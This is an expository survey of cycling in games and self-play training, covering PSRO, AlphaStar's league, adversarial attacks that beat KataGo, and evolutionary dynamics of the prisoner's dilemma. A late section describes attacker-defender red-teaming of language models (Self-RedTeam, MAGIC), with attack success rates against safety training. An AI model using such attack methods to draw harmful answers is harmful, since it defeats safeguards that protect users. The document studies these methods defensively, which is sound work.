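Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that most games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents how much the strategies at that height beat one another in cycles. They argue that an enjoyable game rewards practice, so stronger players mostly beat weaker ones, but also allows several styles that counter each other. They expect style to matter less among the best players, so the shape narrows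 at the top. It also narrows at the bottom, because few strategies lose to almost everything.

They measured the width by Nash clustering, which works as follows:

1. Collect many strategies and fill in their cross-play matrix.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of these strategies. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
3. Put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into one cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest.

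A transitive game without ties yields clusters of one strategy each. Rock-paper-scissors yields a single cluster of three, and so do the three checkpoints. The checkpoints' equilibrium plays A and C three sevenths of the time each and B one seventh. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a cluster at least breaks even against any later one when both sides mix their strategies optimally. Cluster size can overstate cycling, though, because strategies that always draw with each other may also share a cluster.

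They applied the method to nine games. Eight were small board games: Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, 3×3 Hex, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. They built about 1,000 players for each of these from standard search programs, varying how far each player looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used a table of results between 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar. In all nine games, the clusters were largest among players of middling strength.

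This evidence is suggestive, but the samples are tiny compared with the games. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies. The sampling may also have helped to narrow the top. Czarnecki and colleagues ran each search program with 50 random seeds to get different players, and the programs moved at random when they couldn't see to the end of the game. A program that looks nine moves ahead can see to the end of any game of tic-tac-toe, so its 50 copies should play alike, which leaves few distinct strategies near the top. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar agents to beat earlier ones, so the early agents lose to nearly all the others. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the result describes AlphaStar's population and not necessarily StarCraft II.

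They also proved that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof gives every strategy a number and splits the board into halves with 180 free points each. A player reveals its number by the order in which it places stones on its own half, and there are more than 2^1000 possible orders. Once both players know both numbers, they look up the winner in a table fixed in advance, and the other player resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a single cycle through all the strategies. But these strategies deliberately lose games, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect them to be weak and unlikely to appear in human play. The proof also doesn't establish how often such cycles arise in training.

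### Evidence from human players

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in more than a billion games from two online chess sites. They grouped players by Elo rating, treated each group as one strategy, then calculated Nash clusters and counted rock-paper-scissors triplets. Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700, where most of the players were, and fell towards either end. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the same method on over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found the most cycling at middle ratings.

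Each rating group, though, averages over many people with different styles, so it isn't a single strategy. Neighbouring groups are also almost equally strong, so chance alone can reverse a result and create a cycle. Where two groups had no games against each other, both studies used the result that Elo's formula predicts, which never produces cycles. These gaps are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so filling them this way may explain some of the narrowing. Running the same procedure on simulated players who follow Elo's formula exactly would show how much.

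Li and colleagues also report a cycle in self-play, among three successive versions of a Xiangqi program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. The reported win rates were 62, 54 and 63 per cent, although the paper's text names the wrong pair for the last figure. Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games, a result of 54 per cent is within one standard error of even, so the cycle may not be real.

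### Do cycles fade as skill rises?

If the spinning top is narrow at the top, a program might escape its cycles simply by getting stronger. This is plausible for games like chess and Go, which have no chance and no hidden information. Any such game of finite length has a deterministic strategy that never loses a two-game match in which it plays each side once. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, so that strategy can't belong to a cycle. However, this argument doesn't rule out cycles among strategies just below the best.

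In games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, there may be no such strategy. In Colonel Blotto, players secretly divide their troops between several battlefields, and whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters in this game kept growing as strength rose. The battlefields are interchangeable, so a player that favours some of them becomes predictable, and the best play mixes evenly over all rearrangements of its troops. They found a similar pattern in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Nash clustering counts deterministic strategies, so these results don't mean that every strong program must be beatable. A single network that randomises well can be close to equilibrium, which is what DeepNash aims for in Stratego.

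The hopeful reading also assumes that learning algorithms move up the spinning top the way people do. An algorithm that only has to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that exploits their weaknesses but does poorly against others. Czarnecki and colleagues point to the exploits that people found against OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, and suggest that cycles can affect algorithms more than they affect human players.

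Finding no cycles in a cross-play matrix doesn't prove that the game has none, because the matrix covers only the agents tested. If you only see rock and paper, paper looks better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems outclassed may be part of a cycle you have only partly seen. In the disc game, Bertrand and colleagues proved that a set of players is fully transitive if the centre lies outside the polygon that encloses them, and fully cyclic if it lies inside. A self-play run that has covered a third of a lap around the centre therefore produces checkpoints in perfect order, each beating all earlier ones, but adding one agent from the opposite side of the disc can make the set cyclic.

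### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested Elo's formula on eight collections of real results: chess, Go, Renju, Scrabble, tennis, StarCraft, Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models. In most cases they fitted ratings to one part of the data and checked whether adding these to newly fitted ratings improved predictions for the rest. If each player had one fixed score, the old ratings would add only noise. All eight collections failed the test. This rules out Elo's exact formula but not transitivity, since the three players of Bertrand and colleagues would fail it too. In most collections, most pairs of players had never met, so cycles are hard to test for directly.

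Tang and colleagues then compared how well different rating systems predict the next game. In StarCraft, plain Elo predicted better than a version that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, with an average error of 0.571 against 0.583 (guessing 50–50 gives 0.693). They attribute results like this to sparse data, because a more flexible model needs more games per player. The data for Hearthstone, a card game, covered 27 players with about 4,600 games each. There the flexible model predicted better, reducing the error from guessing by 0.008, against 0.003 for Elo. Chatbot Arena had even more data, with 129 models and about 23,000 comparisons each, but the flexible model predicted no better than Elo. Any cyclic part in those comparisons is therefore probably small on average, though it could still be large for particular prompts.

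*Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which 20 language models played each other at five board games, 2,850 games in all. For each pair, the researchers drew an arrow from winner to loser, then looked for loops. The longest loop included 19 of the 20 models in tic-tac-toe and 17 in both Gomoku and Reversi. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that a model's skill doesn't carry over from one opponent to another. But the tournament can't separate cycles from luck, because each pair played each board game only three times. A model that wins 60 per cent of its games against another still loses a best-of-three match 35 per cent of the time. If coin tosses had decided every match, there would almost certainly have been a loop through all 20 models. Chess had far fewer loops, but more than half of its games were draws, which add no arrows.

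Better evidence comes from Core War, a game in which small programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise these programs over many rounds, in 96 runs with different starting programs. In one version, each new program only had to beat the previous round's winner, as in plain self-play. The winners formed many rock-paper-scissors triplets, but the share of 317 human-written programs that they could beat or draw with also rose on average from round to round. General progress and cycling therefore occurred together, as the split into two parts allows. When each new program had to face up to ten earlier winners, the number of triplets fell by 77 per cent.

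## Does training against many opponents stop the cycling?

Training against old opponents, such as the earlier winners in Core War, reduces cycling because the agent can't simply return to an earlier strategy that one of them beats. For example, the successor to a scissors player can't just go back to rock if it also has to play against paper. But someone still has to decide how often the agent plays each old opponent, and old opponents can't prepare it for a strategy that training has never produced.

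### Training against past copies

The simplest version of this idea is fictitious self-play, which saves a copy of the agent at regular intervals and picks each opponent uniformly at random from all the copies. It adapts fictitious play to neural networks. However, fictitious play's convergence guarantee assumes exact best responses, and a network trained for a limited time only approximates one.

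In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) compared this kind of training with plain self-play in rock-paper-scissors, using networks trained by reinforcement learning. Under self-play, the policy cycled through the three moves indefinitely. They then trained six policies, each against the average of the ones before it. The first played mostly rock and the second played paper, but the later ones moved towards playing all three moves equally often.

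Equal chances become wasteful as the collection grows, because the agent already beats most of its old copies nearly every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the full account of AlphaStar, therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the agent's chance of beating an old copy, the agent meets that copy with a probability proportional to

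f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats 99 old copies 95 per cent of the time and always loses to one other. With equal chances, that one opponent gets 1 per cent of the games, and learning to beat it would raise the average win rate by only one percentage point. With p = 2 it gets 80 per cent of the games. This matters most in non-transitive games, where an agent can have an excellent average and still lose every time to a rare counter-strategy.

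But an agent learns little from opponents that always beat it. For struggling agents, Vinyals and colleagues instead used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents.

### PSRO: solve the table, then answer the solution

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, a method from 2017, works out the weights from the results themselves. (An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, such as a run of reinforcement learning.) It goes as follows:

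1. Start with a small pool of policies, play them all against each other and record the payoffs in a table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a policy from the pool.
3. Train a new policy to be a best response to that equilibrium mixture.
4. Add it to the pool, fill in its results and go back to step 2. Stop when no new policy can beat the mixture.

Suppose PSRO plays rock-paper-scissors, starting with only "always rock" in its pool. The best response is paper. In a pool of rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is the even mix, which nothing beats, and PSRO stops. Self-play produces the same first three policies but then goes back to rock, while PSRO plays a mixture of them. In a transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the strongest policy,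 so PSRO becomes ordinary self-play, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out.

PSRO always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if it uses exact best responses. This version is also called the double oracle algorithm. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) give a short proof in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. If neither player's best response is new to the pool, the current mixture is already an equilibrium of the whole game. Otherwise the pool grows, which can happen only finitely many times because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

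The pool can grow for a very long time, though. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, two players each secretly pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the highest number allowed. But if the highest number in the pool is M, the best response is never above M + 1, because winning by exactly one scores more than winning by a larger margin. PSRO therefore raises the pool's highest number by at most one each round. If players enter their number as 20 binary digits, the game itself stays small, but it has about a million possible numbers, and from a random start PSRO needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. Training doesn't cycle in this game, but it is very slow, even though the equilibrium consists of a single policy.

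A pool may also have to be large because the equilibrium mixes many policies. If one player picks a string of k binary digits and the other has to guess it, the first player must use all 2^k strings equally often, so an exact solution needs a pool of that size. An approximate solution needs far fewer, because with t strings in the pool the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, regardless of k. Zhang and Sandholm report that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play, even in games with far too many positions to list.

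The pool improves more steadily than the mixture PSRO is currently playing. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, define a pool's population exploitability as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. They proved that it never rises from one round to the next and reaches zero after finitely many rounds in a finite game, but the exploitability of the current mixture can rise. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the pool of rock and paper has a population exploitability of 1/3, which a player achieves by playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest. PSRO's own mixture is then "always paper", which has an exploitability of 1. Someone who stops PSRO early can therefore end up with a much worse policy than the pool allows.

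Neural networks weaken the guarantee because researchers can't be sure whether a network has found the best response or is stuck at a merely good one. They therefore stop each training run early, which leaves undertrained policies in the pool. Each new policy may also have to learn the basics of the game from scratch, against increasingly strong opponents. *NeuPL* puts the whole pool into one network and keeps training all its policies together. Its convergence proof still requires true best responses and a large enough pool.

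### When variety is the wrong target

PSRO stops adding policies once its pool contains an equilibrium. Playing that equilibrium avoids losing on average, but it may not exploit weak opponents. In the disc game, a pool of three players spaced evenly around the centre already contains the equilibrium, even if they are so close to the centre that they barely beat each other.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant of PSRO that continues training, called rectified Nash response. It trains each policy in the equilibrium only against the policies that it beats or draws with, so that each one builds on its strengths and ignores its weaknesses. They tested it on Colonel Blotto, with three areas and ten coins, and on a continuous game of the same kind. It produced stronger pools than PSRO with equilibrium weights or equal weights, and the last agent from plain self-play did worst. But a pool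 of every agent from the self-play run slightly outperformed both standard PSRO versions in Blotto, although it came last in the other game. Some of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from keeping the old policies.

Ignoring weaknesses can keep training from finding an equilibrium. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that beats each of the other three by 0.3 points. The only equilibrium is to play it every time. Once the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, ordinary PSRO trains against an even mix of all three. The old actions average 0 against that mix and the fourth earns 0.3, so PSRO finds the fourth action at once. The rectified version trains rock only against rock and scissors. Against an equal mix of those two, rock earns 0.5 and the fourth action still earns 0.3, so training sticks with rock. The same happens with paper and scissors, and the pool never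 improves. Yao and colleagues note that this variant is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium even when it converges.

Later variants reward each new policy for being different as well as for winning. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), a typical example, proves that each new policy strictly enlarges the pool's "gamescape", the set of all payoff profiles that mixtures of the pool can achieve against the current opponents. Yao and colleagues proved that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting closer to equilibrium. A policy can enlarge the gamescape by losing in a new way. Two policies can also have identical results against the current opponents even though only one of them would help against later ones. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of the field, repeats the criticism.

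Yao and colleagues instead measure variety by behaviour, rewarding a new policy for being far from every mixture of the policies already in the pool. Adding to the set of available mixtures can never raise population exploitability. They proved that if their method converges, it has found an equilibrium, but a network with a limited training budget may not converge. In their experiments, the method also produced less exploitable policies than earlier variants.

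### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar shows what training against many opponents looks like on a large scale. Its league had 12 learning agents, which Vinyals and colleagues trained for 44 days. Each started from a network that imitated human games, and a penalty kept it from straying too far from human play. From time to time the league saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new opponent, and by the end it held almost 900 of them. The agents came in three types:

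- **Main agents**, one for each of StarCraft's three races, were the ones meant to become strong. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against the whole collection, with priority for the hardest opponents. The other 15 per cent went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, trained to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter won more than 70 per cent of its games against all three, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the human-imitating network.
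- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that beat everyone in the collection. They had a 25 per cent chance of a reset each time the league saved them.

An exploiter is useful if it finds a weakness in the main agents' play, even if it isn't a good all-round player, because its copies stay in the collection until the main agents have learned to beat them. In PSRO's terms, the exploiters supply best responses that the main agents might never have faced otherwise.

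Vinyals and colleagues measured each part's contribution in smaller runs, on one map and with one race. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. To check for forgetting, they recorded the current agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. They estimated the exploitability of whole leagues by playing them against each other, using the best mixture of agents from each. A higher score in the last column means the league is harder to exploit.

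| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past copies, equal chances | 1,143 | 69% | |
| All past copies, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% | |
| Current copy only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% | |
| Half current copy, half hardest past copies | 1,540 | 71% | 6% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | | 35% |
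| The same, plus both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | | 62% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent, but it forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions, and at a typical point in training at least one of them beat it more often than not. Fictitious self-play forgot much less, but it learned so slowly that it ended up 376 points below plain self-play after the same amount of training. Splitting the games between current and past opponents fixed the forgetting without losing any strength.

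Adding the exploiters made the largest difference after that. Without them, the half-and-half agent was slightly stronger than the plain self-play agent and forgot far less, but its league scored only 6 per cent. An agent can therefore hold up well against its own past versions and still be easy to exploit. The league scores start from the half-and-half version, so they don't show how much less exploitable the full league is than plain self-play. They also come only from matches between trained leagues, and a true best response could beat those leagues more often.

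In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycling by calculating the Nash equilibrium over all players that existed at each point in time. The equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players. One player, for example, entered it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it. If training had cycled, old players would have regained weight. This is good evidence that AlphaStar didn't cycle through its own past players. But the league explicitly trained the main agents to beat those players, so the result is weaker evidence about opponents from outside the league.

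Evidence from outside the league is also favourable, but limited. The main agents kept improving against 17 held-out agents, each trained to follow a particular human strategy, and AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. But it played those people anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't measure how well it would perform if the same people could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. The theorem for fictitious play also doesn't cover the league, because the league weights its opponents unevenly and trains each agent for a limited time.

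### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In 2023, researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and it won 97 per cent of games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but KataGo is superhuman and easily beats them, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

The literature calls the adversary's method a "cyclic attack". "Cyclic" refers to a ring of stones on the board, not to cycling in training. KataGo misjudges the safety of its own ring-shaped group and loses it.

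Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness through nine rounds of training. In each round, they first trained the defender, which played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When the defender's win rate stopped rising, they froze it and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most games or reached its training limit.

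They then played all the adversaries against all the defenders. Except when the defender searched very little before moving, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. A simple explanation is that its training data still included games from every earlier round. The adversaries also beat the defenders from earlier rounds, even though their training data did not go back that far. This was an arms race rather than a cycle, in which some old attack would have started working again.

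The defender was still vulnerable after the arms race. The final adversary won 42 per cent of its games against the final defender, even when the defender searched 65,536 positions ("visits") per move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The adversary's training used only 26 per cent as much compute as the defender's, which includes KataGo's original training.

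Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders. It started from an early version of the 2023 adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. With less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, it found its own ring attack and won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4 per cent. The original adversary had won 97 per cent at that setting against the undefended program, so the nine rounds made attacks considerably harder.

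The new attacks were mostly variations on the old one. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human defending against them. The defender learned to handle each variation but not the general idea. In PSRO's terms, the defender's pool contained nine adversaries but not the best response to the defender. A defender can beat every opponent so far and still lose to the next one, so those wins don't show that the arms race is over.

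The ninth adversary beat all the defenders that the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight had trained against. Those defenders had looked robust because the earlier adversaries did fairly poorly against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

The released version of KataGo has also been trained on positions from the ring attack since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 65 per cent of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from that adversary too, but another new adversary then won 56 per cent of its games against a network from May 2024, at 65,536 visits.

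A different network design didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program trained that way only meets an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and in the nine rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. They suggest finding ways to generate many different attacks with less compute, or replacing plain self-play with PSRO or DeepNash's method. Their experiments didn't test either proposal on Go.

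### Attackers and defenders in language models

Researchers now train language models for safety in a similar way. An attacker rewrites requests to draw a harmful answer from a defender, a judge model scores the answer, and both sides learn from the score. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train two separate models in turns, expecting opposite goals to pull a shared network in conflicting directions. In both systems, half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

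Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem that the defender answers every possible prompt safely if the two policies are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. In their game, an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender and a safe one, even a refusal, scores at least 0. The attacker wants the score to be low. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the score to −1, so at equilibrium the score would already be that low. But then the defender could do better by refusing everything, so the policies would not be at equilibrium.

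Wen and colleagues point out that if the defender chooses its answers at random, this proof guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. On prompts that the attacker never sends, good answers could offset an occasional unsafe one. Their theorem uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, sent or not. If a safe refusal is always available, every answer such a defender gives is safe.

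Both theorems describe an equilibrium, and neither shows that training reaches it. Liu and colleagues say so. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge model, so the guarantee can't be more reliable than the judge.

An approximate equilibrium would also give a guarantee. Suppose neither side could gain more than ε by changing its policy. The defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so its current score is at least −ε. The attacker could lower that score by at most another ε by always sending the same prompt, so the defender's average score on every prompt is at least −2ε. But ε is hard to measure, because that requires knowing how well the best possible attacker would do, and the attacker from the training run gives only a lower bound on that.

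The training curves in Self-RedTeam look encouraging. The defender started out weak, but by the end of training the judge rated nearly 100 per cent of its answers harmless, and the attacker succeeded less often. Training against a changing defender also kept the attacker from collapsing onto one tactic. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86 per cent of its attempts, whereas under self-play no tactic made up more than 30 per cent.

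Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 requests and compiled the results in a cross-play matrix. The attacker improved at first, then the defender caught up, and after that the results changed less and less. Wen and colleagues describe this as the game stabilising and reaching an equilibrium.

A plateau would look the same. Both teams stopped training at step 200, and Self-RedTeam's learning rate fell throughout, which makes any process appear to settle. In MAGIC the two sides swapped turns every 15 steps, allowing at most a couple of dozen turns. A slow cycle might not have completed in that time. The attacker may also have stopped finding new attacks, as some of the Go adversaries did. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's search depends heavily on its starting examples and the model's size.

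Liu and colleagues' results give another reason to treat a near-perfect training score as weak evidence. The defender they trained on a fixed set of attacks took even less time than the self-play defender to reach almost 100 per cent, but did worse on other tests.

Those other tests show that the models had not reached the equilibrium in the theorems. At the equilibrium in Wen and colleagues' theorem, the share of harmful answers would be zero. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests, MAGIC reduced that share from 70 to 20 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 58 to 8 per cent for one with 14 billion. Self-RedTeam reduced it from 74 to 37 per cent for the 14-billion model. Each team counted harmful answers with the same judge that had supplied the rewards, but the two teams used different judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

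Attack programs from outside the training run also retained some success. After Self-RedTeam, a multi-turn attack still succeeded on 66 per cent of its targets against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76. After MAGIC, the success rate in a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 95 to 85 per cent. That test is demanding because it counts a target as lost if any one of ten strategies works. Single-turn attacks weakened more, and the success rates of several fell by about half.

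It is less clear whether the improvement comes from training against a changing opponent. In Self-RedTeam's comparison on the 14-billion model, 51 per cent of answers on WildJailbreak were harmful after training against a fixed set of attacks, compared with 37 per cent after self-play. In MAGIC's comparison on the 7-billion model, a defender trained against a frozen attacker gave only 13 per cent harmful answers, compared with 20 per cent for the full method. But it also answered only 81 per cent of harmless requests on one test, compared with 95 per cent for the full method. Training both sides seems to have given MAGIC a better balance between safety and usefulness rather than simply more safety.

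The test that exposed weaknesses in the Go defender would give better evidence of how close these models are to equilibrium. Researchers would freeze the finished defender, train new attackers against it from different starting points, and record how the attackers' success grows with compute. If the defender were close to equilibrium, their success would stay low however long they trained.

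## Do agents that can cooperate also cycle?

In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In many other situations both sides can gain by cooperating, but learning can still go in circles. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The usual payoffs are:

| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Other cooperates | Other defects |
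|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, although each would earn 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. If they play only once, learning settles on defection and does not cycle.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 per round. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 5 − 4δ per round. This is less than 3 if δ is above one half, so in games that last more than two rounds on average, tit-for-tat players have no reason to switch to constant defection. But a population of constant defectors is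 also in equilibrium.

### From defection to tit-for-tat and back

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a finite population in which each player always defected, always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and random mutations occasionally switched a player to another strategy. Tit-for-tat players had their payoff reduced slightly because they had to keep track of their opponent's moves. The population cycled from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection.

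The payoffs show why. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, work them out for very long games. If x, y and z are the shares of constant defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, the three strategies earn on average

defect: x + y + 5z
tit-for-tat: x + 3y + 3z − c
cooperate: 3y + 3z.

In a population of defectors with a few tit-for-tat players, defectors earn 1 and tit-for-tat earns 1 + 2y − c, so tit-for-tat does better once its share y exceeds c/2. With c = 0.1, that threshold is 5 per cent, which a small population can reach by chance. When the defectors are gone, tit-for-tat earns 3 − c and unconditional cooperators earn 3, so the cooperators take over. A rare defector then earns 5 − 4y, which is more than 3 once fewer than half the players use tit-for-tat.

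The population stays in each phase until the next strategy takes over. Imhof and colleagues found that the population's average over time can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat, even though constant defection is the only strict equilibrium (one where any player who switches strategy alone does worse).

But *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) shows that this result reverses when occasional mistakes replace the cost of tit-for-tat. Large populations with the same three strategies then spend practically all their time at constant defection. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other, and in the long run their average payoff drops from 3 to 2.25. Unconditional cooperators therefore replace them easily, and defectors then easily replace the cooperators. Leaving defection is much harder, because the chance that a single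 tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors shrinks exponentially with the population's size.

Toupo and colleagues studied infinitely large populations, where chance has no effect. They used the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. The equation is also the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, so it can describe a single program adjusting its probabilities in self-play. Without mutation, defectors take over permanently. With mutation in only one direction, such as from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, the population can enter a limit cycle, a loop that populations starting nearby move toward. In the zero-sum games described earlier, play instead stayed at a distance from equilibrium determined by its starting point. Limit cycles exist for all six possible directions of mutation,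 but only for some combinations of mutation rate and cost. At other values, the population settles on a steady mixture or on defection.

### Can win-stay, lose-shift stop the cycle?

In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed win-stay, lose-shift as a better strategy than tit-for-tat. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, get 1 each, and go back to cooperating. The strategy also stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by chance, because a player who defects against one by mistake earns 5 and keeps defecting, which leaves the cooperator with less. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every second round.

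Imhof and colleagues calculated how often each strategy would prevail in a population of 10,000 with rare mutations and occasional mistakes. In their version of the game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player a benefit b:

| Benefit b | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 92.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
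| 2.5 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The outcome changes at b = 2 in very large populations. A defector playing against win-stay, lose-shift gets b every second round, which averages b/2 per round, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn b − 1 each per round. b − 1 is larger than b/2 only if b is above 2. Tit-for-tat is never common, but it helps to displace the defectors. Without it, b would have to be at least 3.

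In this model, one strategy can practically end the cycle if cooperation is valuable enough. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie exactly at that threshold. A defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 against win-stay, lose-shift, the same as each of two win-stay, lose-shift players earns against the other. Mistakes reduce those two players' payoffs more than the defector's, so the defector does slightly better. The outcome also depends on which strategies are available. When Imhof and colleagues added a forgiving tit-for-tat that cooperates after one defection in ten, it prevailed 67 per cent of the time at b = 2, although win-stay, lose-shift still dominated at b = 2.5.

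### No strategy is safe from every indirect invasion

Three or four strategies are a tiny sample of the ways to play a repeated game. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered every deterministic strategy, however long its memory. They draw on their earlier proof that, if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium can be invaded indirectly. First, a neutral mutant, which does exactly as well as the current strategy, spreads by chance. A third strategy, which couldn't have invaded before, can then exploit the mutant. When tit-for-tat gives way to defection, the neutral mutants are unconditional cooperators.

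Indirect invasions can also move a population out of defection. A player who defects first and then copies the opponent behaves exactly like a constant defector in a population of defectors, so this strategy can spread by chance. A newcomer who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies loses the first round against these copiers, but both players cooperate from the second round on. With a continuation probability of 0.75 and the payoffs above, the newcomer averages 2.25 per round against the copiers, who earn only 1 against each other. Against constant defectors it would average about 0.56, which is why it couldn't invade them directly.

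García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players whose strategies were small machines that could have any number of internal states. Mutations added or deleted states, or changed what the machine did in them. The populations kept moving between cooperation and defection. In their earlier study, indirect invasions made up more than 80 per cent of the moves away from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. They conclude that smarter strategies won't end the cycles.

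This conclusion is less certain when players make mistakes. Neutral mutants are common because two strategies that always cooperate with each other never reach the situations in which they would act differently. Mistakes create those situations, so the differences begin to affect payoffs. Imhof and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable among all strategies of finite complexity when players make mistakes. But García and van Veelen cite a 1991 simulation by Kristian Lindgren that found cycles even with mistakes, among strategies that remembered up to five moves. The result for mistake-free games therefore doesn't prove that cooperation always collapses when players make mistakes, and the stability of one strategy doesn't guarantee that a population will reach it.

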